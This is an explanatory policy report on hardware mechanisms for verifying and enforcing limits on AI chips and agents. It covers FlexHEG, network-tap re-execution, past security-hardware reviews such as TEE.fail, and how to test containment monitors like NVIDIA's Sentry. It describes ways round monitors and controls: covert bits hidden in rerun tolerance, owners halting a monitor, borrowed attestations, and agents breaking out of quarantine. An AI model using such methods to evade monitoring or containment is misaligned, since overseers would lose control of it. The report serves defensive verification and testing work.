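Chip features that would reassure the US government alarm the Chinese government. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible security risks in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". In December 2025, when NVIDIA announced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

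NVIDIA's denial that its chips have back doors is compatible with Fleet Intelligence, which is software that a customer installs and which can only read data. But a Chinese official can't confirm the denial by reading the software's source code, because a back door could be in the chip's closed firmware or in the silicon. The regulator's suspicion doesn't show that a back door exists, but NVIDIA can't prove that there is none in a chip that outsiders can't fully inspect.

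The US government needs to know that the chip's answers are true even if its owner is hostile, while the Chinese government needs to know that the chip sends nothing else and that nobody abroad can disable it. A secret mechanism might satisfy the US government, but only an open one could satisfy both. The same problem would arise in any treaty limiting AI development, because each side would have to rely on hardware in the other's data centers.

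### FlexHEG, a referee inside the box

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposal for chips that enforce rules both sides have agreed on. It adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip. Instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip have to pass through this processor, which checks them against the rules. Its design and software would be open so that each side could search them for back doors.

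Both processors would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure. If someone drilled into it, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside. The chip could then no longer prove its identity, and the guarantee processor could be set to disable the chip entirely.

Suppose two countries agree to notify each other before anyone trains a model above a certain size. Each guarantee processor would count the computation its chip performs and exchange signed totals with the guarantee processors on neighboring chips. If the combined total approached the limit without a valid notice, the guarantee processors would stop passing data between the chips. The design is "flexible" because the countries could later change the rule without replacing the hardware. They could require both governments to sign any change, so that neither could secretly turn the limit into a kill switch.

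An open design would make the guarantee processor easier to examine than a GPU, but each side would still have to confirm that the delivered chips match the design, which requires the inspections described earlier. The design also can't prevent some enclosures from erasing their keys by accident. If this happened to 0.1% of a million chips each year, owners would lose 1,000 chips, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these losses but also make attacks easier.

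FlexHEG is still a research proposal, and buyers can't order an AI chip with these protections. The treaty example depends on counting computation on the chip, which Ansari ranked among the least mature mechanisms. No one has measured how the guarantee processor affects speed.

### Watching from outside the chip

In low-trust monitoring, the two sides examine a few devices simpler than an AI chip, so the chip itself does not have to be trustworthy. The first of these devices is the network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. A tap between groups of chips records a hash of everything that passes. The hash reveals nothing useful about the traffic, but it prevents the owner from changing the record later.

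The owner then declares what the chips were doing. The verifier picks a stretch of work at random, and the owner supplies the program, data and starting numbers for it to a small set of separate machines that both sides have inspected. Those machines run the work again and compare the result with the recording. They report only whether the two match, so the owner doesn't have to reveal the model to the verifier. Depue's reproduction of DeepSeek's starting numbers is a simple example of this kind of re-execution, done without the owner's cooperation.

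Random selection reduces how much of the record must be rerun. If 10% of the recorded stretches contain undeclared work, rerunning 29 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one. A large secret training run needs a lot of computing, so it would be hard to confine to a tiny share of the record.

An honest rerun may not match the original output exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and a cheater can hide information in it. Suppose a data center produces a billion tokens a day, and for 1% of them the verifier can't tell from the rerun which of two tokens was correct. Each of those tokens can carry one hidden bit, for a total of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a day. That is enough to leak stolen passwords, but far too little to coordinate the training of a large model,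 which can require chips to exchange gigabytes at every step.

Taps between groups of chips also can't detect a job that runs within one group. The verifier could make the groups smaller, but that requires more taps on faster cables.

This approach is easier to start than FlexHEG because taps and ordinary servers are available now, but the system that connects them is not ready. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urged the US government to speed up work on verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other. Two governments could begin by testing the system on a single cluster, with each inviting the other's experts to try to cheat it.

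Even a perfect system of taps would cover only the data centers the other side had declared. To find a secret one, a government would need other evidence, such as inconsistent sales records, unexplained power use or an employee willing to disclose it.

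## What have earlier outside reviews of security hardware found?

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip would also send a copy of the key that the government could unlock, so that agents with legal authority could listen in. The government refused to publish the chip's design, including its cipher, Skipjack, which was created by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency. To reassure the public, the government invited outside experts to examine the cipher and publish their findings.

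Since then, outsiders have tested security hardware in several other ways, sometimes with the vendor's source code and sometimes with little more than secondhand equipment. Their findings have depended heavily on what access they had.

### The Clipper chip

The five panelists describe their work in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They came from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. One panelist was from AT&T and was working at the time on a phone device the company was building around the chip. The cipher's designer explained it to them in full, and NSA staff helped them run tests on the agency's supercomputer. They first met on June 21 and reported on July 28.

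Five weeks was far too short for a full attempt to break the cipher, which the panel estimated would take many person-years. The panel mainly reviewed how NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, and added some tests of its own. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 36 years for trying every Skipjack key to cost as little as trying every DES key did at the time of the review. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack this way for 30 to 40 years, or of anyone finding a shortcut. It put off judging the rest of the system because parts were still being designed.

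Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, soon tested some of the rest. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed to let him publish his results. He had no secret documents and used only the card's ordinary interface. In 1994 he reported that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless.

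The government didn't dispute this. That June, NIST, the US standards agency, said in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. NIST added that the method took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call. That was a fair point about phones, but NSA intended the card Blaze tested for email and other data, where a delay matters less.

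The panel's favorable verdict is compatible with Blaze's finding because the panel asked whether a stranger could read the messages, while Blaze asked whether the device's own user could escape the limit built into it. Anyone relying on hardware to enforce limits on AI needs to know whether its users can escape them. NIST's reply also suggests that a verifier should ask the designers which known weaknesses they have decided to accept.

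In June 1998 the government published Skipjack. The next day, after several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted their first analysis, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. By July 2, they had an attack on a variant of the cipher. The attack did not break Skipjack itself, so the panel's verdict still stood after that first week, but it shows how quickly outsiders can start analyzing a design once it is public.

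### A certified security module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component that stores a computer's secret keys and signs statements with them. It is supposed to protect those keys even from someone who controls the computer's software. Intel's TPM and one from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics both had security certificates. In *TPM-FAIL*, a study disclosed in November 2019 and published in 2020, researchers tested TPMs in ordinary computers without access to their designs. They found that the time some TPMs took to sign something revealed information about the key. They recovered a key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes.

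The Hacker News (2019) reports that the researchers told both companies in February, about nine months before going public. The companies issued fixes. An attacker with a stolen key can forge the module's signature.

It is less clear what the certificates covered. inks' *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019), a copy of the researchers' summary, argues that certification can miss even attacks that the evaluators explicitly checked for. But Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) quotes a certified evaluator who replied that the scheme behind STMicroelectronics' certificate doesn't necessarily include this type of analysis. A buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't have known whether the evaluation had missed the attack or never tested for it.

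### Source code and the vendor's engineers

Google has had much better access than Blaze or the TPM researchers. It rents out servers that use AMD's and Intel's confidential computing. It has reviewed AMD's version once and Intel's, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), twice.

| Product | Access | Time | Vulnerabilities or issues | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor (published May 2022) | Source code and production chips | Began in 2021 | 19 | Fixed all |
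| Intel TDX 1.0 (April 2023) | Source code before release | 9 months | 10 | Fixed all before release and made 5 further changes |
| Intel TDX 1.5 (February 2026) | Source code and a working machine | 5 months in 2025 | 5 | Fixed all by publication |

Forshaw (2022) reports problems in AMD's processor ranging from misused cryptography to memory errors in the firmware. AMD (2022) credits reviews with Google, Microsoft and Oracle for finding the flaws it fixed in May 2022.

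The first Intel review shows why it helps to involve the vendor's engineers. SecurityWeek reports that the team identified 81 possible ways to attack TDX, ten of which were real vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit*, Intel's engineers cleared up ambiguities in the documents and code through shared issue trackers and regular meetings. Outsiders working alone might have spent months on the other 71 possible attacks. Intel fixed nine of the ten vulnerabilities by changing its code. For the tenth, it changed its instructions to the companies that write start-up software for servers, so that fix works only if those companies follow the instructions.

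Google began the earlier review before the product shipped, so no customer ever ran the flawed version (Google Project Zero, 2023). The later review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), came after release. It found a flaw that would have let the server's operator take over a customer's protected machine completely, and four others that leaked confidential memory from TDX's own firmware. All five were in the version customers were using at the time. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its own customers.

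Experts had already spent nine months reviewing the product, but this serious flaw came in with code that Intel wrote after that first review. Version 1.5 added almost 35,000 lines of code, mostly for new features such as moving a protected machine from one server to another while it runs.

Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed version 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities, yet Google found new ones. The overlap between two teams' findings can help outsiders estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 8 flaws, another finds 10, and only 2 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 10 flaws are perhaps a quarter of the total. That suggests about 40 flaws, of which the teams have found 16. The estimate is rough, and usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. A vendor that commissioned two separate reviews could publish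 all three counts without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Even Google could not examine everything. Swidowski and colleagues could not get the source code for a component that checks whether the server's configuration is safe, and they describe that component as undocumented, closed and complex. They also left out attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory use. Google is not a neutral party, since it sells services built on these chips. It has good reason to look hard for flaws, because it wants to find them before they harm its customers. Its size also gives it access that a university or a small country would struggle to get.

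Customers can sometimes check that a fix has reached them. For a later high-severity flaw in AMD's technology, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed the minimum firmware versions that fix it, and customers could compare these versions with the attestation from their own machine.

### What physical access adds

In the fall of 2025, academics published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server. All three exploit weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. The hardware for one of them, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the attack. Intel and AMD had used software to fix an earlier flaw that the university's researchers found in 2024, but Battering RAM worked despite the fix.

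The attack with the widest reach is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The researchers spent under $1,000 on the kind of equipment that an earlier study had estimated would cost about $170,000. They extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation from a machine whose security status was fully up to date, as well as secrets protected by AMD's equivalent technology. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a server's owner already has.

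TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's GPUs. The H100's confidential mode works only with a processor that has its own confidential computing, as Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, so a weakness in the processor can undermine the GPU's protection. Chuang and colleagues ran AI applications without hardware protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer. A customer who checked NVIDIA's signature and the firmware measurements would have found nothing wrong, because the attestation came from a real GPU in good condition, even though that GPU wasn't doing the customer's work. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, attributes this to NVIDIA's attestation not being tied to a particular protected machine.

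The researchers told Intel in April, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, and went public on October 28. AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel likewise has not changed its position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

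Intel says it disclosed the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it has a point that these findings should not have been a surprise. The academics mainly showed how little an attack could cost, which nobody could have learned from Intel's documents. Far fewer people worry about a limitation that takes $170,000 to exploit than about one that a hobbyist can exploit for less than $1,000.

### When "out of scope" is a fair answer

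A vendor is entitled to say which attackers its product is meant to stop. Intel told Goodin that a full solution to physical attacks would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of ownership. Intel's early version of the technology used stronger encryption but protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers often have to protect terabytes, and encrypting that much in the same way would slow them down badly.

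Pointing to the threat model is a less fair answer when the vendor's marketing contradicts it. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen other organizations whose assurances were similarly confusing, misleading or false. A verifier should rely on the threat model in the technical documents and ask the vendor to correct any advertisement that goes beyond it.

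For AI enforcement, it depends on who owns the hardware:

- When a company uses a DPU to contain its own agents, the exclusion is reasonable, because the company wants the limits to hold. None of the three attacks targeted a DPU in any case.
- When a hospital rents servers from a large cloud company, the exclusion is tolerable if the hospital trusts the company's guards and staff. Goodin notes that physical security at the biggest providers is very strong, though it isn't clear whether a government could order one of them to attack its own machines.
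- When the owner is the adversary, as with a smuggled chip or a treaty, the exclusion removes the very attacker that the hardware has to resist.

A customer can't tell from attestation alone which of these situations applies. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user can't verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Secret Network, one of the blockchain services affected, had let strangers join and relied on attestation to keep them honest. It responded to one of the attacks by admitting only known operators and suspending new applications.

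Intel advises anyone relying on its attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can help by showing which machines they control. This is sensible for the hospital. But a government checking on a hostile owner can't accept that owner's word about the building, so it would need inspectors, seals or cameras. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility before trusting it. This check is harder to use for export controls, because the chip's location is what's in dispute.

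TEE.fail exposed keys in Intel's processors. It does not show that anyone has extracted the identity key from an NVIDIA GPU, which a smuggler would need to defeat a location check. Still, a smuggler with a shipment of chips worth $30,000 each could afford far better equipment than Chuang and colleagues used, and could ruin several chips while practicing.

New proposals for AI also exclude physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, describes a way to prove properties of an AI model but assumes that the H100 is trustworthy. A regulator could use such a system on a cooperative company's servers, but it would prove little about a company willing to physically tamper with its own servers.

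Availability is another important exclusion, alongside physical access. Intel doesn't guarantee that TDX will keep a protected machine running, since whoever controls the server can refuse to give it resources. That hardly matters for keeping data secret, but it does matter if the protected program is a monitor meant to restrain an AI system. The owner could stop the monitor without breaking any of Intel's guarantees, so the rest of the system would have to block the AI whenever the monitor stops responding.

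### Signs of improvement

Hardware gets better, sometimes because of outside pressure. Nertney describes how NVIDIA added protections over several generations: the V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, a later generation added a separate chip to check whether the firmware was still valid, and the H100 added confidential computing. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but Chrapek and colleagues report that the next generation encrypts both.

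Some of these improvements make outside review harder. Starting with its T4 chip, NVIDIA encrypted its firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses, but this also makes it harder for honest researchers to find them.

A product's latest version also isn't necessarily its safest. Intel's newer processors have an optional integrity check that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail works on those same generations. Expanding protection from small areas on personal computers to whole servers also weakened the encryption. Vendors can trade security for capacity in this way without most customers noticing.

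### Which access found which flaws

| Access | What outsiders found | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Secret design and its designers, for five weeks | No weakness in Clipper's cipher | Whether the finished device enforced its limit |
| A working device and its ordinary interface | A way around Clipper's limit; keys leaking from certified TPMs | What parts of the device they never triggered would do |
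| Source code and the vendor's engineers | Misused cryptography, memory errors, and a complete takeover of a protected machine | Whether the code that Intel withheld was safe |
| The server itself, and control of its software | Stolen attestation keys, and GPU attestations that vouched for the wrong machine | How many flaws remained in the firmware |

Reviewers with the least access found a surprising amount. Blaze needed only a borrowed card, and the TPM researchers needed only ordinary computers. Both tested whether a finished product did what its maker promised, which is easy to neglect when reviewers have thousands of lines of code to read. But a tester limited to the ordinary interface would probably have missed most of what Google found, because many of those flaws appear only in unusual sequences of commands that a reviewer would be unlikely to try without seeing the code.

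### What the record leaves out

Researchers who break a product publish a paper, but those who try and fail usually move on to something else, so these cases can't show that security hardware always breaks. Readers would see 20 papers whether 20 of 25 teams succeeded or 20 of 100, though the success rate would be 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

When a product resists attack, published reviews tend to mention it only in passing. The TPM researchers also tested TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton, but they reported extracting keys only from Intel's and STMicroelectronics'. The Clipper panel is a rare case of experts publishing a favorable result, which they did because the president had promised beforehand that they could report whatever they found.

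The number of reported flaws doesn't show how secure a product is. Intel (2026) advertises in its annual security report that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. AMD's firmware may well be worse, but AMD may also have looked harder or disclosed more. The totals also depend on what each company counts. Intel issued no public vulnerability identifiers for the ten flaws Google found in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, and it declined to issue one for the physical attacks it considers out of scope. If vendors use these totals against each other, they will have a reason to search for and disclose fewer flaws.

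Published attacks limit what a vendor can claim, because the cost of a successful attack is the most that a similar attacker would need to spend. A lack of published attacks is much weaker evidence about security. On October 22, 2025, the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that known attacks did not directly apply to servers with the newer type of memory or to Intel's TDX. This was accurate, but TEE.fail, which works on both, became public six days later.

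## What access, benchmarks and institutions would independent testing need?

An outsider could test NVIDIA's best-known claim, that Sentry quarantines agents in milliseconds, without learning the company's secrets. They would need a working system, a recorder on the network cable and permission to publish the result. Testing other claims requires more access. Testers can't show that a DPU's own software is free of exploitable flaws by attacking it from outside, and a government that distrusts a chip's owner needs testers who can open the machine.

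### Five levels of access

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks outside tests of AI models by how much of the model the tester can see, from only its inputs and outputs (black-box) to everything (white-box). Hardware tests can be ranked similarly, with an extra level for testers who have physical access. An unlocked test unit is most useful at that level. This is a chip with working debugging connections that accepts firmware the tester has modified.

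| Access | Latency claims | Overhead claims | Containment claims | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Shows whether the claim is complete enough to test | Same | Can reveal routes the product doesn't cover | A few days of reading |
| Purchased or rented system | Settles the total delay for that setup | Settles the cost for the jobs tested | Can disprove a claim or estimate a failure rate for a fixed set of attacks | The system, plus about $170 per run for a strong AI attacker |
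| A customer's configuration and logs | Shows which stage is slow and whether the customer's settings match the tested ones | Settles how often real work is wrongly stopped | Shows whether the policy or the wiring leaves a way out | Staff time and the customer's cooperation |
| Firmware source and design documents | Finds slow paths for someone else to time | Explains a result but can't replace it | Finds flaws that outside attacks would probably miss | Months of expert work |
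| Unlocked test units with physical access | Times each component separately | Measures each component's power use | Shows whether one laboratory could defeat the chip as its owner | From under $1,000 to well over $100,000 in equipment, plus ruined chips |

Renting hardware is enough for many overhead tests. Anonym's engineers, for example, measured the overhead of confidential computing on an H100 in Google's cloud. Renting is much less useful for measuring latency, because a cloud customer can't attach a recorder to the provider's cable. Borrowing a system from the vendor solves that problem but lets the vendor choose and tune the machine. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, buys the products it tests from ordinary shops for this reason. Testers of AI hardware should do the same when they can, and disclose any loans.

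NVIDIA's architecture also runs on desktop machines such as DGX Spark, according to Help Net Security. A small laboratory could use one of these machines to test OpenShell, but it would need a BlueField-4 to test Sentry.

A customer's logs would be especially useful if outsiders could trust them. NVIDIA says Sentry provides tamper-evident records of what agents do. A tester who owned a system could check those records against a recorder outside the system. If the two agreed over thousands of trials, an auditor could rely more on the same kind of record from a customer's data center that had no such recorder.

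Reviewers can inspect source code without keeping a copy. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy it. A chipmaker could similarly let reviewers read and build its firmware in a locked room, compare their build's hash with the official version's, and leave with only their notes. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format for AI models but currently unfeasible. On-site review should be easier for firmware, since the security firms in the S.A.F.E. program already review vendors' source code.

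The cost rises steeply with the level of access. At an assumed $25,000 a month per expert, three people testing latency and overhead for two months would cost $150,000, and 299 runs by an AI attacker would add about $50,000. A team of four reading source code for five months, as long as Google's second review of Intel's TDX took, would cost $500,000. These figures are rough, and the $150,000 excludes the price of the server. The cheaper project should come first because it would answer the questions about speed that NVIDIA's advertising raises most often.

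### Permission to publish

Software companies have long used license terms to stop customers from publishing measurements of their products. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a database researcher whose tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s.

In August 2018, the license for an Intel processor update barred users from publishing "any Software benchmark or comparison test results". The update changed the processors' internal code to fix a set of security flaws called Foreshadow. Customers had good reason to want those results because, as SecurityWeek noted, fixes for similar flaws had slowed some work significantly. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, withheld the update over the license, and the open-source advocate Bruce Perens publicly accused Intel of gagging its users. Intel backed down within days, according to The Register (2018). Debian's ability to refuse to distribute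 the fix probably helped, and a university that wants to test one server has no such leverage.

NVIDIA uses similar clauses today:

- NVIDIA's terms for networking products, last modified in November 2025, cover DOCA Argus, the part of Sentry that reads a server's memory. Customers need written permission before they give benchmark results or performance data to anyone else, apart from an exception set out in a separate document.
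- NVIDIA's *DOCA EULA*, the license for the software on which NVIDIA built Sentry, defines benchmark results as confidential information. It also prohibits reverse engineering and bypassing any security mechanism in the software, which is a large part of a red team's job.
- NVIDIA's terms for BlueField DPUs prohibit disclosing benchmark results, and NVIDIA's evaluation license prohibits disclosing any test results without consent.

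The first two documents are older than Sentry and don't mention it, so different terms may apply to Sentry itself. But a cautious university lawyer would probably assume that the two documents cover at least its components.

These clauses haven't stopped all outside testing. NVIDIA's general license, which also governs confidential computing, contains the same restriction, yet several outside groups published the confidential computing measurements described earlier. They may have had permission or qualified for the exception, or NVIDIA may have chosen not to object. A researcher planning a six-month project would want to know which explanation is correct. OpenShell's Apache license has no such restriction.

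The general license does allow private audits. A customer may share NVIDIA's confidential information with independent external auditors who need it for their work and agree to keep it secret. A company could therefore hire an auditor to examine its installation and give its regulator a report if the regulator ordered it to, but the public and the company's customers would learn nothing from the audit.

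American law restricts testers less than these contracts do. Copyright law generally prohibits breaking software locks, but an exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has also been not to prosecute good-faith security research as computer hacking. Neither protects researchers from being sued for breach of contract. In 2003, a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause against publishing reviews and benchmarks, but the court objected to the clause's deceptive wording and did not ban all such restrictions.

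NVIDIA could remove most of this uncertainty by adding one paragraph to its license that allows anyone to publish measurements of Sentry, as long as they list the versions and settings they used. NVIDIA would still be free to dispute the results.

### Reporting a flaw

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to treat security testing as an offense if the tester follows its rules. NVIDIA offers a limited safe harbor through its vulnerability disclosure program, which covers all its products but does not pay testers. NVIDIA does not consider testing "unauthorized" if it complies with the program's terms.

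Those terms fit websites better than enforcement hardware. They exclude attacks that require physical access, compromised user accounts or a position between two communicating machines, and they prohibit denial-of-service testing. But overloading the monitor is one of the most important tests of Sentry, and a test of an exported chip has to include physical attacks. NVIDIA probably wrote these rules to protect its own services and other people's computers. The company should make clear that testers may use these methods on machines they own.

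A slow quarantine also isn't necessarily a vulnerability. A tester who finds that Sentry takes 900 milliseconds to quarantine may have no flaw to report, and the program's promise might not cover publishing that result.

NVIDIA's policies conflict on when a tester may speak publicly. The disclosure program requires testers to get written permission before publishing a finding. NVIDIA's *PSIRT policies*, the rules of its product security team, allow anyone who reported a flaw to discuss it once NVIDIA has released a fix or other mitigation information. In both cases NVIDIA controls the date, and the program sets no deadline. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

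Ninety days may be too short for firmware, because server makers have to test an update and customers have to interrupt their work to install it. The researchers who broke the TPMs waited about nine months before publishing. A reasonable rule might be 90 days for ordinary software and nine months for firmware or silicon, with a neutral organization deciding on extensions. Some hardware flaws can never be fixed, but the deadline still gives customers time to move sensitive work elsewhere.

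NVIDIA now has a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. As of November 26, 2026, it offered between $150 and $15,000. But the bounty covers only the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to build and run software on GPUs. It does not list BlueField, DOCA, OpenShell or Sentry. Someone who broke out of Sentry's quarantine could report it through the unpaid program and might get a public acknowledgment.

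Even if NVIDIA added Sentry to its bug bounty program at current rates, the top reward would be half the price of an H100. Intel used to pay more, but *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) reports that those payments appear to have stopped in September. Intel gave no reason, and its new program offers no rewards.

### What Apple opened, and what it kept closed

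Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a good example of a company giving outsiders useful access to a security system it still controls. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone can send it to Apple's servers. Apple promises that nobody, including its own staff, can read the request there.

In October 2024 Apple invited any researcher to check that promise. It published a detailed security guide, the source code of some important components under a limited license, and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can inspect the software, start it, send it requests and modify it. Apple included the start-up code and the firmware of its security processor in readable form, which it had never done for another product. It offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

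Apple also connected this research to the servers people use. It records the measurements of each software release in a public log that nobody can change undetected. An iPhone checks an attestation from the server and sends its request only if the server's software is in the log. If a researcher finds that a release is sound, users therefore have some evidence that the server is running the same release. NVIDIA's attestation also lets a customer match a chip to approved firmware, but outsiders can't read most of that firmware.

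Apple gave researchers very good documents, part of the source code and a free virtual environment in place of a purchased system, but no physical server. Researchers can't use the virtual environment to find a fault in the silicon or test whether someone could extract a server's keys, so people still have to trust Apple on both. Apple says it photographs each server's components before installation and has an outside observer monitor part of the process. That is reassuring, but the observer works under Apple's arrangements.

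The program was probably easier for Apple than it would be for NVIDIA. Apple doesn't sell these servers, so it risks less by showing rivals how they work. It also runs all of them, while Sentry will run in many companies' data centers with different wiring and policies. NVIDIA could still copy the cheapest parts: a public log of every Sentry release, a simulated BlueField-4 that researchers could run it on, and a bounty. A simulator wouldn't give meaningful latency figures, but it would let thousands of people look for ways past the gateway.

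### A benchmark that vendors can't easily game

Outside testers need shared benchmarks as well as access, or their results won't be comparable. If one laboratory tests Sentry with ten agents and another tests a rival with 500, a buyer can't tell which product is faster. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in 2025, "We don’t have good benchmarks for agent-aware architectures and hardware". According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho wanted to measure the slowest responses as well as efficiency and power, and called for hardware to be monitored constantly rather than only during debugging. Ho also argued for building kill switches into hardware, because software safety work assumes that the hardware will work as intended. Without a benchmark, OpenAI would have trouble telling how well a supplier's kill switch works.

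The obvious example to follow is MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. In its "closed" division, everyone runs the same AI models under the same rules, so the results are comparable. In its "open" division, companies may change the model to demonstrate a new idea. A shared program sends the requests and records the times. In the test that imitates a busy server, it sends them at random intervals. Competitors review each other's submissions before publication, which works well because they know the tricks and have a strong incentive to object. MLPerf also separates systems that customers can buy from previews and research projects.

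A benchmark for enforcement hardware could borrow most of this. The quantities below are only a starting point:

| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Workloads | Agents write code, query a database, research on the web and handle office documents, each at three levels of load |
| Violations | 100 published kinds and 100 held back, with new held-back ones every round |
| Attackers | Named AI models with safeguards off and control of the server, plus a human red team |
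| Latency | Containment latency for every trial, with the median and the 99th and 99.9th percentiles |
| Containment | Share of violations blocked, stopped late or missed, reported separately for published and held-back kinds |
| Overhead | Correct tasks per hour, added delay, power, extra hardware and wrongful stops |
| Configuration | One setup for every test, using only settings and versions that customers can get |
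| Audit | An outside laboratory reruns one submission in five, chosen at random |

The rule about configuration matters most because, without it, a vendor could turn on every detector for the containment test and turn most of them off for the overhead test. Both results would be accurate, but no customer could get both from the same configuration.

Organizers can check whether a vendor has tuned its product to the test by keeping some violations secret. Suppose they write 200 kinds of violation and publish a random half. If a product stops 98 of the 100 published kinds but only 80 of the 100 secret ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Customers should then give more weight to the lower score, because a real agent won't restrict itself to published methods.

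Those violations would be hard to keep secret. MLPerf's participants run the tests on their own machines, and a security monitor records what agents do, so after one run the vendor would have a log of every held-back violation. The organizers would need to either run that part of the test themselves, on a machine that can't send anything to the vendor, or retire each violation after one use. MLCommons has some experience with this problem, because its AILuminate benchmark for chatbot safety keeps many of its prompts private.

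The audit doesn't have to cover every vendor to discourage cheating. With a 20% chance of an audit in each round, a vendor that cheats in five rounds has a 67% chance of being audited at least once. The penalty for cheating should be serious, such as withdrawing all of that vendor's results.

The organizers could set a limit on wrongful stops, say one in 10,000 tasks, and compare the other results only among products that stay below it. They should avoid combining all the results into one score, which could reward a monitor that stops every task.

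A safety benchmark would share two of MLPerf's weaknesses. Participation is voluntary, so a company can skip a test it expects to lose. Engineers also spend months tuning their submissions, so ordinary customers often get lower speeds than the published results. Letting universities and customers submit results for products they own would help with both problems, but for NVIDIA's hardware that would require changes to the license terms. The biggest difference from MLPerf is that a containment test involves an attacking model, so its results should expire when the organizers adopt a stronger one.

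### What existing certificates examine

Buyers already use several certification schemes for security and safety. None would show whether Sentry stops an agent in time, though each would be of some use.

| Scheme | What it examines | What it would leave open about an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Whether an encryption component uses approved methods and protects its keys; higher levels add resistance to tampering | Whether the monitor notices or stops a forbidden action |
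| Common Criteria | Whether a product meets a written set of security requirements, with varying amounts of testing and design review | Anything the requirements omit |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Source code and design documents, against a threat model | Speed, overhead and each customer's configuration |
| Functional safety (IEC 61508, or ISO 26262 for cars) | Whether a system stays safe when parts fail or designers make mistakes | What happens when an intelligent attacker causes the failure |

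Accredited laboratories test products against FIPS 140-3, an American and Canadian government standard. Certification could give a verifier more confidence in the keys behind an attestation. A salesperson might use the certificate to suggest much more than that, so a buyer should check which component it names. For example, the encryption inside a DPU could pass even if the gateway beside it let everything through.

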